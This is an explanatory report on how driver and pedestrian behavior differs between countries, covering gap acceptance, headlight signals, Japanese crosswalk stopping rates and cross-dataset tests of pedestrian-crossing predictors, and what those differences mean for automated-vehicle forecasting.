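If 720 cars an hour pass on the main road and the follow-up time is 3 seconds, a critical gap of 4 seconds lets 717 cars an hour enter. A critical gap of 5 seconds lets in 587, which is 18% fewer. An engineer who borrowed the shorter gap from another country could design a junction that is too small, so engineers use local measurements to recalibrate capacity manuals, the handbooks of formulas and default values for estimating how much traffic a road can carry.

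Default values can be wrong even in the country they were written for. The US *Highway Capacity Manual* estimates the speed of freely moving traffic at 5 mph above the posted limit. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (Huang, Zhang and Peng, 2018) compared that estimate with data from 321,945 trips around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Drivers went much faster than the estimate on highways with low limits, but kept close to the limit on local roads.

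The average critical gap also depends on what people drive. Earlier studies summarized by Sutantaviboon and Kanitpong found that motorcyclists at priority junctions accept much shorter gaps than other drivers, and that turning buses, vans and trucks need longer gaps than cars. A city with many motorcycles would therefore have a shorter average critical gap than a city with mostly cars, even if the car drivers in both were equally cautious. To compare drivers between cities, researchers have to analyze each type of vehicle separately.

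A one-second difference in critical gap is enough to reverse a forecaster's prediction. On the logistic curve used for the invented cities, 68% of drivers with a critical gap of 4 seconds would take a gap of 4.5 seconds, compared with 32% of drivers with a critical gap of 5 seconds. A forecaster trained on the first group would predict that a driver from the second group will pull out, and would be wrong about two times in three. Adding vehicle type to its inputs could correct the error if the difference came from the share of motorcycles, but not if it came from how cautious the drivers are.

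### Who adjusts when a car joins a motorway?

In *Towards Understanding Worldwide Cross-cultural Differences in Implicit Driving Cues*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2024) review how drivers communicate through lights, gestures, horns and changes of speed. They report that when a car on a slip road (an on-ramp) draws level with a car on the motorway, British drivers expect the joining car to accelerate, while German drivers expect it to slow down. They also report that drivers on main roads in China commonly slow to let others in from a side road, even when they have the right of way, and that North American drivers seldom do.

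Ehrhardt, Merat and colleagues (2024) reported the contrast between British and German drivers in *Comparing implicit communication via longitudinal driving dynamics*, but it looks weaker in their full results. They tested 27 drivers in a simulator in Leeds and compared them with 32 from an earlier study in Karlsruhe. Each participant joined a motorway beside another car, then drove past a second slip road where another car was joining. The other car accelerated, held its speed or slowed to 50 km/h. After each encounter, participants rated how cooperative the other driver had been and how critical the situation was.

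When the other car was joining, participants in both countries rated slowing down as the most cooperative and least critical behavior. Dong and colleagues report a difference between the countries only in a questionnaire after the drive, which asked what participants would prefer the joining car to do. British participants chose acceleration most often, followed by slowing, while German participants clearly preferred slowing.

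The participants also drove differently. When the joining car held its speed, most Germans accelerated so that it would merge behind them, while the British let it in ahead significantly more often. When the joining car slowed, about a third of the British participants braked so sharply that it still merged ahead of them, which no German participant did. A model trained on the German drives would often mispredict which car ends up in front in Britain.

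These differences may come from the roads. British slip roads mostly have two lanes and are fairly straight, while German ones usually have one lane and often curve, and the researchers built each simulated route to match. The simulators and speed limits also differed, so Ehrhardt and colleagues analyzed the two samples separately. They concluded that automated vehicles could probably drive the same way in both countries.

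### Following distance and driving style

How closely drivers follow the car in front depends heavily on the type of road. Huang and colleagues used 98 cars in and around Michigan to measure time headway, the distance to the car in front divided by the following car's speed. Drivers averaged 1.42 seconds on highways, or about 39 m at 100 km/h, and 2.07 seconds on local roads. This 0.65-second difference is larger than the spread among the middle half of highway drivers, who ranged from 1.21 to 1.60 seconds.

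A highway dataset from one country and an urban dataset from another would show different headways even if the drivers were identical. *Cross-Cultural Analysis of Car-Following Dynamics* (Taourarti, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2025) compares ten open datasets from several countries that include both highways and city streets. A national difference in such data means little unless it holds within each type of road.

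*StylePredict* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2020) compared driving styles in Pittsburgh, New Delhi, Beijing and Singapore. Its program treats each vehicle as a point and links it to the vehicles nearby. The program classes a car as overspeeding if it keeps forming links with new, slower vehicles, since this means it is moving faster than the traffic around it. It recognizes overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving from movement toward or away from the middle of the group. It then fits a curve to each of these measures over time and uses features of the curve, such as its steepness, to judge how likely each maneuver is.

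In the American recordings, 83% of aggressive maneuvers were overspeeding and 17% were sudden lane changes. In the Indian recordings, overspeeding, overtaking and sudden lane changes accounted for 27% each, and weaving for 18%. Chandra and colleagues conclude that drivers are more likely to speed in sparse traffic made up mostly of cars, as in the United States and Singapore, and more likely to move sideways in dense, mixed traffic, as in India and China.

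These percentages are shares of the aggressive maneuvers, so they don't show that drivers in Pittsburgh speed more often than drivers in New Delhi. They also don't measure assertiveness, meaning how small a gap a driver takes and how rarely the driver gives way. The samples may have been tiny, because eleven maneuvers split 3, 3, 3 and 2 would give exactly the Indian percentages, and six split 5 and 1 would give the American ones.

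The argument rests partly on how closely the program's timing of a maneuver matched that of people watching the video. For weaving, the average error was 0.06 seconds in India and 1.28 seconds in Singapore, and the researchers link smaller errors to behavior that is more common in a place. But a program can also time a rare maneuver accurately. The Singapore recordings had only two frames a second, compared with ten in the American ones, which makes precise timing harder. The Singapore recordings are also private, so other researchers can't easily check the result.

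Chandra and colleagues use one city to represent each country, and they attribute the differences largely to traffic. Crowded roads leave little room to speed, and motorcycles and three-wheelers are more likely to weave. A driver who moved from Pittsburgh to New Delhi might therefore soon drive much like everyone else there. The contrast still matters to developers, because a forecasting model trained in Pittsburgh would have little weaving in its training data and would probably predict that too many vehicles in New Delhi will stay in their lanes.

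### One signal, opposite meanings

Drivers also use lights and horns to show what they are about to do, but the meaning of a signal can differ between countries. According to Dong and colleagues, two quick flashes in Hungary mean thanks or that the driver is yielding. In Germany, a double flash means the driver intends to overtake or merge into another lane.

This is possible because a flash by itself only attracts attention, and its meaning is a convention, like the side of the road people drive on.

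A forecaster trained where flashing lights has a different meaning could do worse than one that doesn't use the lights at all. Suppose that half of all drivers yield in each of two hypothetical cities. In the first, 40% of drivers who yield flash their lights, as do 5% of those who don't, so a flash raises the chance that a driver will yield from 50% to 89%. In the second, those percentages are swapped, so a flash lowers the chance to 11%. A forecaster trained in the first city would still predict 89% in the second, and the automated vehicle might pull out in front of a driver who had just warned it to stay back. A forecaster that uses only positions and speeds would avoid this error but miss a useful cue in both cities.

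The evidence for particular meanings is weak. Dong and colleagues relied partly on blogs and experts' impressions, and they note that scientific comparisons of light signals and gestures are rare. Their list may also mix different lights, since the British entry, a warning that one's own vehicle has a problem, seems to refer to hazard lights and the German one to flashing headlights.

In Germany and the Netherlands, drivers may legally use the horn only as a warning, and they rarely honk. Dong and colleagues, relying largely on popular articles and blogs, describe honking in India as very common, with drivers using it to manage traffic, to express anger and as part of social life. If this is right, a honk is good evidence of danger in Germany but much weaker evidence in India.

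### Which contrasts hold up?

Much of the evidence on speeding comes from questionnaires. In one that Dong and colleagues summarize, Greek and Swedish drivers reported ignoring speed limits on residential roads less often than Turkish and Finnish drivers did. On motorways, Greek and Turkish drivers reported the least speeding. It is therefore hard to rank countries by their drivers' respect for speed limits, because the order changes with the type of road.

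In a survey of 32 countries, drivers in North America and Europe reported more speeding than those in Asia, Oceania and Africa. The answers depend on what people are willing to admit and on how often their roads are clear enough for speeding, so they cannot show who would drive faster on the same road.

Stated preferences can be unreliable. In the motorway study, British participants who were joining the motorway rated a car that held its speed as the least cooperative, but in a questionnaire after the drive, the same participants said they would prefer the other car to hold its speed. Ehrhardt and colleagues conclude that people often need to experience a situation before they can judge it.

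Recordings avoid this problem, but they also reflect differences in congestion, vehicles and road design. Observers recorded a higher yielding rate at the crosswalks in Ankara than at those in Doha, but this may not reflect a difference between Turkish and Qatari drivers. Different roads and simulators may also explain why British and German participants differed in the order in which they merged. Participants in both countries preferred the joining car to slow down, which is more convincing because they agreed despite those different conditions.

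A flash of the headlights reportedly means opposite things in two countries, a difference that congestion and lane width cannot explain. If the reports are right, this is the clearest case here of people responding differently to the same situation. To find out how much it would reduce a forecasting model's accuracy, researchers would need to record how often drivers in each country flash their lights and what they do next.

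## Do the differences come from culture, law, road design or traffic?

How much a forecaster has to relearn in a new city depends on why people there behave differently. A camera or a map shows road width and traffic density, so a forecaster trained on enough wide roads and heavy traffic at home can apply what it learned to similar streets elsewhere. Differences with these causes are mostly covariate shift. An unwritten expectation, such as drivers' belief that pedestrians will wait, isn't visible in the scene. It causes concept shift, and a forecaster can learn it only from how local people behave or from a description of it. Law falls between these two cases, because a developer can look up a rule but not how often people follow it.

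### Road design and traffic

Pedestrians in both Strasbourg and Wuhan behaved differently on wider roads, but comparisons between streets can mislead because different people may use them. Changing one street and watching what its users do gives more convincing evidence.

*千葉県船橋市におけるRRFBの実証実験の報告* (Yoshimura 吉村, 2026) describes a trial of this kind in Funabashi, a city near Tokyo. In January 2025, researchers installed a flashing beacon at a crosswalk on a four-lane road. When a pedestrian presses a button, yellow lights flash at drivers for ten seconds. The researchers filmed the crosswalk for 24 hours before the installation and five times over the following year. They also filmed a crosswalk about 100 m away that had no beacon.

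Before the trial, 43.4% of drivers yielded at the first crosswalk and 44.8% at the second. A year later, 61.4% yielded at the first, which had a beacon, even when the beacon's lights were off. At the second, which had no beacon, 51.8% yielded. Yielding therefore rose by 11 percentage points more at the crosswalk with the beacon. There was only one crosswalk of each kind, so something else about the site could have contributed. But much of the same traffic presumably passes both, so a difference between populations is unlikely to explain the result.

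Knowing that a crossing has a beacon would not be enough to predict the beacon's effect. One month after the installation, 38.8% of drivers yielded when the lights were off, fewer than before. Eleven months later, with the same equipment, 61.4% did. Over the same period, pedestrians went from pressing the button 40 times a day to 397 times. Yielding rose more among bus and taxi drivers than among drivers of private cars. Yoshimura suggests that bus and taxi drivers had seen the beacon in use more often because they pass it repeatedly. If so, part of the effect of the road's design came from a habit that drivers took months to learn.

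Traffic is a good explanation for much of what pedestrians do in Mumbai and Dhaka. It is a weaker explanation for the difference between Strasbourg and Inuyama, where pedestrians at unmarked crossings used very different gaps in traffic even though the streets were closely matched.

### Law and enforcement in Japan

Japanese drivers must stop at a crosswalk without signals if someone is crossing or about to cross. The penalty is up to three months in prison or a fine of up to 50,000 yen, and the fixed fine for an ordinary car is 9,000 yen, according to the Niigata Prefectural Lifelong Learning Center (新潟県立生涯学習推進センター, 2024). A ranking in the Miyagi Prefectural Police's *信号機のない横断歩道の一時停止率* shows that 85.2% of drivers stopped in Nagano prefecture in 2021, compared with 10.3% in Okayama. The law is national, so its text can't explain this difference.

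The ranking comes from a yearly survey by the Japan Automobile Federation (JAF), a motorists' organization. Honda's *なぜ長野県は「信号機のない横断歩道」の一時停止率が全国で最も高いのか？* reports that a JAF employee crosses 50 times at each of two undisclosed crosswalks in each of the 47 prefectures, always standing in the same spot and using the same timing. It also reports that the crosswalks had stayed the same since the survey began in 2016. In 2021, the observers recorded 8,281 vehicles (SoraNews24, *Only 30 percent of Japanese drivers stop for pedestrians at crosswalks*, 2021), an average of about 176 per prefecture.

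Two crosswalks cannot represent a whole prefecture. In the 2021 JAF survey, 51.4% of drivers in Miyagi stopped, but *信号機のない横断歩道でのドライバーの一時停止状況*, a Miyagi police report, found that about 90% stopped at 11 other sites there in 2023. The two rates would not be comparable even if they came from the same year, because the police survey observed ordinary pedestrians and left out commercial vehicles. Year-to-year changes in the JAF survey are more informative, provided that JAF has kept to the same crosswalks.

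The table's national rates and police figures are from Yoshimura, except the 2026 national rate, which is from the newspaper Oita Godo Shimbun's *信号機ない横断歩道の一時停止率、大分県39.4％で最下位 JAF調査、全国平均61.1％* (2026). The rates for Tochigi prefecture are from TEAM STOP TOCHIGI's *ずっと止まれる栃木県 啓発キャンペーン* (2026), a leaflet from a local road safety campaign.

| Year | Drivers who stopped, Japan | Drivers who stopped, Tochigi | Police cases for obstructing pedestrians, Japan |
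|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 7.6% | – | 111,142 |
| 2017 | 8.5% | – | 145,292 |
| 2018 | 8.6% | 0.9% | 181,290 |
| 2019 | 17.1% | 13.2% | 229,395 |
| 2020 | 21.3% | 14.2% | 290,532 |
| 2021 | 30.6% | 31.0% | 325,796 |
| 2022 | 39.8% | 44.9% | 336,504 |
| 2023 | 45.1% | 74.8% | 312,250 |
| 2024 | 53.0% | 67.9% | 323,268 |
| 2025 | 56.7% | 67.8% | 301,152 |
| 2026 | 61.1% | – | – |

Tochigi went from the lowest rate in the country to the third highest in five years, gaining 30 points in the final year alone. Other prefectures have changed abruptly too. Niigata was last in 2023, with 23.2%, and reached 49.0% a year later. Miyagi rose from last in 2020 to fourth in 2021. The drivers in these places were mostly the same people from one year to the next, and their basic values and the width of their roads probably didn't change much.

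Small changes are harder to explain. Tochigi's fall from 74.8% to 67.9% could easily be due to chance, because each year's figure is based on about 176 vehicles. The campaign leaflet attributes the fall to a moment of slackness.

It is unclear whether policing caused the national rise in the share of drivers who stop for pedestrians. Police cases against drivers who failed to stop rose by 63% between 2016 and 2018, while the stopping rate rose by only one percentage point. The rate then doubled in a single year. After 2022, cases fell by 11% but the stopping rate kept rising, which could mean that the habit had begun to sustain itself. However, enforcement may not have eased, because there were also fewer offenders to catch. If the number of encounters between drivers and pedestrians stayed the same, failures to stop fell by 28% between 2022 and 2025, so each failure became about 24% more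 likely to end in a police case. By the same calculation, that risk was almost six times as high in 2025 as in 2016.

Publicity also makes the cause harder to identify. Tochigi's campaigners call the prefecture's last place in 2018 a dishonorable record and credit the recovery to a joint effort by its residents. Policing, embarrassment and the example of other drivers all encouraged the improvement, and national totals don't show how much each contributed.

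### What values explain

People often attribute a difference to culture when it remains after accounting for roads and laws. One way to test this explanation is to measure people's values and see whether they predict behavior. In *Cross-cultural differences in pedestrian behaviors in relation to values*, Solmazer, Azık and colleagues surveyed 813 people online in Estonia, Greece, Kosovo, Russia and Turkey. Participants rated the importance of ten values, such as tradition, power and security, and how often they did things like crossing on red, forgetting to look, or yelling at another road user.

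After adjustment for age and gender, Greek and Turkish participants reported breaking rules more often than the others, while Turkish and Russian participants reported more lapses of attention and more aggression. The adjustment had to correct for a large age gap, because the Estonian participants were 48 years old on average and the Russians 22.

The researchers grouped the values into broader dimensions. They expected people who valued conservation (tradition, conformity and security) or the welfare of others to take fewer risks, and people who were open to change or valued their own success and power to take more. But the relationships differed between countries. In Greece, people who were more open to change reported breaking the rules more often (a correlation of 0.22), but in Estonia there was no such relationship (0.01). Estonians who put more weight on success and power reported breaking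 the rules less often (−0.20), contrary to what the researchers expected, while in Greece the correlation was slightly positive (0.10). Even the strongest of these correlations accounts for only about 5% of the variation between people in reported rule-breaking.

Giving Estonians' values to a model that learned the Greek relationship would therefore not improve its predictions. Comparisons of whole countries are no more consistent. Solmazer and colleagues cite work by Özkan and Lajunen, who found fewer traffic deaths in countries that emphasize embeddedness, a national counterpart of conservation, and more deaths in those that emphasize egalitarianism. Gaygısız found the opposite for both values. In the dashcam study, crossing speed also correlated only weakly with national statistics.

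Solmazer and colleagues describe a theory that may explain the inconsistency. Under this theory, values guide behavior mainly where the social situation leaves people free to choose. Where norms or enforcement make the expected behavior clear, people with different values act alike. An Estonian and a Greek, then, might have the same attitude to rules but face different consequences for ignoring a red light.

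Comparisons within one country give better evidence for culture. In an Israeli study that Solmazer and colleagues summarize, Rosenbloom and colleagues watched pedestrians in an ultra-Orthodox area and a secular one. Violations such as crossing on red and failing to check for traffic were more frequent in the ultra-Orthodox area. Both areas had the same national law, but their streets and traffic may have differed. The finding that a religiously conservative community broke more rules also fits poorly with the expectation that conservation values make people careful.

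### Conformity at red lights

The red-light simulations seem to offer a more specific cultural explanation, because only Japanese pedestrians took account of the people still waiting. Pelé and colleagues interpret this difference as strong conformism among Japanese people. But at green lights, they used the simpler rule, which counts only people already crossing, for both countries. If the difference is real, it seems to lie in how pedestrians respond to a waiting crowd at a red light, rather than in a general tendency to copy others.

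Japanese drivers are also a problem for any explanation based on respect for rules. A general respect for traffic law would explain why pedestrians in Nagoya rarely crossed on red in recordings from 2011 to 2015, but not why more than 92% of Japanese drivers in the 2016 JAF survey broke the law by failing to stop at a crosswalk. Conformity could explain both, since pedestrians saw other people waiting and drivers saw other people driving on, but it can't predict what people will do unless we already know what others around them are doing.

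Questionnaires make the difference between the two countries look much smaller. *Vulnerable road users*, a paper on a 2018 survey of 32 countries, reports that 46.5% of Japanese and 65.7% of French pedestrians said they had crossed on red at least once in the past 30 days. A single crossing was enough for a yes. Someone who meets two red lights a day and crosses on 1% of them has a 45% chance of doing so at least once in a month, so the Japanese answer is compatible with the low rate in Nagoya. The French answer is harder to reconcile with Strasbourg, where 76.3% of people who arrived on red crossed against the light. At that rate, almost anyone who met three red lights would have crossed on at least one. Either many French respondents underreported or Strasbourg is not representative of France.

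Researchers can also look for the influence of culture by testing whether people keep their habits on a different street. Spanish and Australian participants behaved differently on the same virtual street, which suggests that people keep some habits, but the samples were very small. The simulator study of British and German drivers can't show whether habits carry over, because each group drove on roads modeled on those at home. A stronger test would have drivers from both countries use both sets of roads, so that researchers could separate the effect of a driver's origin from that of the road.

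### Yielding as a convention

Conventions can explain how people with similar values and the same laws settle into opposite habits. Suppose a driver and a pedestrian reach a crosswalk at the same moment, and each must choose without knowing what the other will do. The payoffs below are invented, with the driver's listed first.

| | Pedestrian walks | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver stops | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
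| Driver keeps going | −10, −10 | 2, 1 |

Two combinations are stable, meaning that neither person could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the driver stops and the pedestrian walks, or the driver keeps going and the pedestrian waits.

People's expectations determine which of the two a city ends up in. If a share p of pedestrians walk, a driver who stops gets p on average, and one who keeps going gets 2(1 − p) − 10p, or 2 − 12p. Stopping is better for the driver when p is above 2/13, or about 15%. If a share q of drivers stop, a pedestrian who walks gets 2q − 10(1 − q) on average, or 12q − 10, and one who waits gets 1 − q. Walking is better for the pedestrian only when q is above 11/13, or about 85%.

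Now suppose the city starts with drivers who never stop. If a campaign raises the stopping rate to 50%, pedestrians still won't walk out, because it is too dangerous, and drivers have no reason to keep stopping when the campaign ends. If the campaign gets the rate past 85%, pedestrians begin to walk, drivers then have to stop for them, and the habit can continue without the police. The model therefore predicts that pressure on drivers will have little lasting effect at first, but that behavior can then change quickly and stay changed after the pressure ends. The same process can also work in reverse, turning a city where drivers stop into one where they don't.

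Real pedestrians usually check whether a car is slowing before they step out, so the true threshold is probably well below 85%. In Ibaraki prefecture's *令和７年度ネットリサーチ「歩行者に対する保護意識及び横断歩道における安全な交通行動」に関する調査結果報告書*, a survey of 1,000 people, the most common reason for not stopping was uncertainty about whether the pedestrian would cross (34.3%), followed by the danger of being hit from behind or overtaken (21.6%). As stopping becomes normal, pedestrians step out more readily and following drivers expect the car ahead to brake. Both concerns then weaken, which gives drivers a second reason to do what other drivers do.

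Drivers in Nagano seem to stop for pedestrians out of habit. The prefecture had Japan's highest stopping rate for ten years running, and pedestrians there customarily bow to drivers who stop, according to *松本で「ながの県民真面目か！るた展」 県民の真面目さ、ユーモア交えて* (Matsumoto Keizai Shimbun, 2026). One card in a set that the prefecture commissioned for its 150th anniversary shows a schoolchild bowing at a crosswalk, and its verse tells children to raise a hand before they cross. A raised hand removes the driver's uncertainty about whether the child wants to cross, and a bow gives the driver a small reward for stopping. It isn't clear whether these customs helped produce the high rate or developed because of it.

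The rest of Japan fits the model less well. A single national convention should have changed quickly, but the national average has climbed for eight years. Many local changes at different times could produce a smooth rise, and the jumps in Tochigi, Niigata and Miyagi are consistent with that. However, Tochigi has stayed near 68% for two years, while a strict two-state model predicts a rate close to 0% or 100%. Drivers differ in how much they mind stopping, and stopping is riskier at some crosswalks than at others, so a stable rate in between is possible. The two-state model is therefore more useful for explaining why change can be sudden than for predicting where the rate will settle.

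### How long do local data stay valid?

Culture, measured as a set of values, explains little of the variation in how people cross the road. Expectations about what others will do, which are also part of culture, explain much more, including how two prefectures with the same law can have stopping rates of 85% and 10%. But researchers often use "culture" for whatever difference remains after they have matched the streets, as with the gaps in Strasbourg and Inuyama. Culture in that sense is an unexplained difference, so a developer can't use it to predict what will happen in a third city.

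Expectations can also change much faster than the word "culture" suggests. In Tochigi, the share of drivers who stop for pedestrians rose by 74 points between 2018 and 2023, almost exactly the difference between Nagano and Okayama in 2021. The share was 45% in 2022. If drivers decide independently, the chance that at least one of the next three would stop was 3% in 2018, 83% in 2022 and 98% in 2023. For a forecaster, using five-year-old data from Tochigi could have been as bad as using current data from another prefecture.

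Data from Nagano would have stayed accurate much better over part of the same period. Its rate was 85.2% in 2021 and 84.4% in 2023, the latter according to the Nagano Prefectural Police (長野県警察), though it had been only 68.6% in 2019. Recordings probably stay valid longest where a habit is well established and nobody is campaigning to change it. They can go out of date within a year where police or campaigners are pressing for change, or within months where engineers have installed something new. Change can also be slow. According to Yoshimura, a manufacturer of flashing beacons told Japanese researchers that the beacons took about seven years to become established in Victoria, Canada.

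Observing 50 drivers is enough to detect a change this large. If 45% used to stop at a crosswalk, chance would typically move the observed rate by about seven percentage points, much less than the 30-point rise to 75%. The count has to be at the same crosswalk as before, since the rate at another one may have already been different.

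## Do pedestrian-crossing predictors trained in one place work in another?

Results from two studies conflict. In one, models that predict pedestrian crossing were trained on one collection of dashcam video and tested on another. All of them lost accuracy, and some did worse than guessing. In the other study, people in Germany and Japan crossed the same virtual street, and models trained on data from one country were often nearly as accurate in the other as models trained there.

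### Swapping two video datasets

Much of the research on crossing intention relies on two public datasets filmed from moving cars. JAAD has 346 short clips, and PIE has about six hours of continuous footage. Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, tested whether predictors trained on one dataset work on the other.

The researchers compared eleven models that predict whether a pedestrian will start to cross. Each received 16 frames, about half a second of video. The simplest used only one of those frames, while others combined images with the pedestrian's pose and position. The researchers trained each model separately on PIE, on all of JAAD, and on a subset of JAAD made up mostly of people trying to cross, then tested each version on all three test sets. They used the same training routine each time and left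 out the speed of the recording car, which only PIE had measured.

Every predictor lost accuracy when trained on the PIE dataset and tested on JAAD, or the reverse. Some did worse than random guesses weighted by the share of pedestrians who cross. The usual ranking of methods also did not hold. General video action-recognition networks did about as well as those designed for pedestrians, and no method was clearly the best.

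Gesnouin and colleagues show the individual swaps only in charts, but they give exact scores for a milder test. They averaged the outputs of three copies of a forecaster, each trained on a different dataset, so one copy had always trained on the matching dataset. They report the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted crossers who crossed with the share of actual crossers the forecaster identified, and is low if either share is low. For I3D, one of the general video networks, the F1 score on PIE was 0.60 with local training alone and 0.49 after averaging. On all of JAAD, it fell from 0.61 to 0.51.

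Some of these scores are lower than guessing would give. About 28% of the pedestrians in PIE cross, so predicting "cross" at random for 28% of them would give an F1 score of about 0.28. The ConvLSTM network scored 0.21 in the averaged test. In the JAAD subset, 62% cross, so predicting that everyone will cross would give about 0.77 if the test portion has the same share. None of the eleven forecasters scored higher than 0.76.

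### Where the footage comes from

*TrajFusionNet* (2025), a paper on a newer forecaster, notes that PIE contains only clear-weather footage from Toronto. Most of JAAD comes from a single Ukrainian city, although papers often describe it as coming from several places in North America and Europe.

*Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving (JAAD)* (Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2016) lists 287 clips from Kremenchuk, 55 from North York, 6 from Hamburg, 5 from New York and 4 from Lviv. These add up to 357, but the dataset has 346 clips. *Agreeing to Cross* (2017), by the same researchers, gives 276 for Kremenchuk, which makes the total correct. About 80% of the clips are therefore from Kremenchuk and 16% from North York, which is part of Toronto, so the two datasets overlap slightly in location.

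Gesnouin and colleagues call the shift between the datasets small, although it is geographically large, mostly between Toronto and Kremenchuk. Comparing the datasets does not isolate the difference between the two cities, however. JAAD was filmed with three models of camera. Pedestrians also take up different amounts of the image in the two datasets, so a network that had learned to recognize people about to cross at one size would be tested on people at another.

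The datasets also differ in whom they include. JAAD concentrates on people who intend to cross, while PIE covers everyone close enough to the road. Both label crossing by whether the person was seen to cross in front of the car, but PIE has a separate label for intention. *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) explains that this label came from people who watched short clips and judged whether the pedestrian wanted to cross. A model trained on it would learn to predict the viewers' judgments, which don't always match what the pedestrian did next.

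A forecaster can do badly without a change of city if the test data includes kinds of pedestrians that were rare in its training data. Forecasters trained on the JAAD subset did badly on the full JAAD dataset, although both come from the same clips, streets and cameras. The full dataset adds about 1,900 pedestrians, of whom only 88 cross. The subset consists mostly of people at the curb, so it gave forecasters few examples of people with no interest in the road. This failure didn't depend on a difference between populations, so the similar failure between PIE and JAAD doesn't show whether people in Toronto and Kremenchuk cross differently.

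### Do the stated probabilities stay reliable?

An inaccurate forecaster is less dangerous if its probabilities are well calibrated, because the vehicle can slow down whenever the forecast is uncertain. Gesnouin and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, they sorted the forecasts into groups, or bins, by confidence, meaning the probability that the forecaster gave to its own answer. They then compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

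ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |acc_m − conf_m|

The sum runs over all the bins, where n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m, n is the total number of forecasts, acc_m is the share of forecasts in the bin that were right, and conf_m is their average confidence. Suppose a forecaster makes 100 forecasts. For 60 of them, its average confidence is 70% and it is right 65% of the time. For the other 40, its average confidence is 90% and it is right 70% of the time. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.11, or 11 percentage points. The researchers also report the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin, which is 20 points in this example. A vehicle that relied on the 90% forecasts would be wrong 30% of the time, three times as often as their confidence implies.

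A more accurate network isn't always better calibrated. Gesnouin and colleagues also report AUC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher score to a random pedestrian who crosses than to one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In the averaged test on all of JAAD, two networks had nearly the same AUC (0.76 and 0.74), but their calibration errors were 20 and 9 points. On the JAAD subset, another network's AUC was only 0.58, but its probabilities correctly reflected how poorly it separated the two groups, with a calibration error of just 2 points.

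Temperature scaling, a common fix for overconfidence, divides a network's raw scores by a constant. Developers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out data of their own. With local training, I3D with temperature scaling had the lowest average calibration error of the six versions tested, at 4.2 points. In the averaged test, its error doubled to 8.5 points, and four of the other five versions did better. A constant that suits the source city may not suit the target city, where the forecaster is wrong more often.

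The change of data does not fully explain the doubling, because averaging several forecasts changes their confidence by itself. For a version of I3D that started from random settings, averaging reduced the error from 16.6 to 9.6 points. With local training, the same network had an error of 7.4 points if it had first trained on a large collection of sports videos. The version with the lowest error in the averaged test, 4.2 points, used a range of possible values instead of a single value for each setting in the network's last layer.

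### One virtual street in Saarbrücken and Tokyo

Zhang and colleagues avoided the differences in cameras and labels by using virtual-reality data that Sprenger and colleagues had collected from 60 people in Saarbrücken, Germany, and 60 in Tokyo. Participants wore headsets and physically walked or ran across the same virtual two-lane street. Cars came from both directions at 30 km/h, with gaps of 2.5 to 8.5 seconds. Each person crossed 60 times: 15 times with no marked crossing, 15 with a zebra crossing nearby, and 30 alongside virtual pedestrians.

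| Measure | Saarbrücken | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait, no zebra crossing | 9.5 s | 12.7 s |
| Median wait, zebra crossing nearby | 7.3 s | 10.3 s |
| Median accepted gap, crossing alone | 6.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Middle half of accepted gaps, crossing alone | 4.5 to 7.5 s | 5.5 to 7.5 s |
| Median accepted gap beside a group that took a 4 s gap | 5.5 s | 6.5 s |
| Median walking speed | 1.43 m/s | 1.48 m/s |

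The Tokyo participants waited about three seconds longer than those in Saarbrücken and let more gaps pass. The median accepted gap was the same in both cities, but short gaps were more common in Saarbrücken, where a quarter of the accepted gaps were 4.5 seconds or less. When virtual pedestrians stepped into a four-second gap, the median accepted gap fell by a second in Saarbrücken and did not change in Tokyo. The Tokyo participants also walked slightly faster, so needing more time to cross does not explain why they waited for longer gaps.

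Zhang and colleagues then trained several kinds of forecaster on each country's data to predict the length of the gap a pedestrian would accept, whether the pedestrian would use the zebra crossing, and the pedestrian's path across the road. The table shows the results for small neural networks. For paths, it gives the average displacement error (ADE) when the networks used only information available before the pedestrian entered the road.

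| Task | Tested in Japan, trained in Japan | Tested in Japan, trained in Germany | Tested in Germany, trained in Germany | Tested in Germany, trained in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted gap, average error | 1.044 s | 1.054 s | 1.075 s | 1.086 s |
| Use of zebra crossing, accuracy | 94.3% | 90.9% | 94.3% | 91.2% |
| Path, ADE | 0.67 m | 0.95 m | 0.69 m | 0.71 m |

The gap forecasts lost almost no accuracy when transferred. In Japan, the network trained in Germany had an error only a hundredth of a second larger than one trained in Japan. The German network's error was smaller in Japan (1.054 seconds) than in Germany (1.075 seconds), but that comparison is not a fair test of transfer because the Japanese choices varied less and were easier to predict.

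These local networks had an advantage because their training data included other crossings by the people they were tested on. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different people in the training and test data, which is closer to what a vehicle faces on the street. In Japan, the German network's error was then 1.069 seconds, compared with 1.032 for the local network. But in Germany, the network trained in Japan did better than the local one, with an error of 1.097 seconds compared with 1.132. Differences of a few hundredths of a second are therefore probably noise.

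Performance did drop on the other two tasks. For the network trained in Germany, accuracy fell from 94% to 91% in Japan, which means about 60% more mistakes. Path error rose by 41% there, while the network trained in Japan did almost as well in Germany as the local one.

The increase in path error came almost entirely from people who did not use the zebra crossing. For them, the error rose from 0.68 to 1.38 m, while for those who used it, it stayed at 0.63 m. In Saarbrücken, people who didn't use the crossing tended to drift toward it, but in Tokyo they went straighter across, so the German network probably predicted a drift that didn't happen.

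Zhang and colleagues removed most of this loss by adding the distance to the zebra crossing and the distances and speeds of the nearest cars, all measured as the pedestrian stepped into the road. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, worked best with these inputs. Its path error in Japan was 0.46 m when trained on German data and 0.42 m when trained on Japanese data. However, the forecast comes later, when the pedestrian is already in the road.

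### Why the gap forecasts transferred

People in the two cities behaved differently, but the differences had little effect on this score. Dividing each error in seconds by the same error in percent, which the study also reports, gives an average accepted gap of about 5.9 seconds in Germany and 6.1 seconds in Japan. The predictions are typically wrong by more than a second, so a difference of 0.2 seconds between the two populations adds little to the error.

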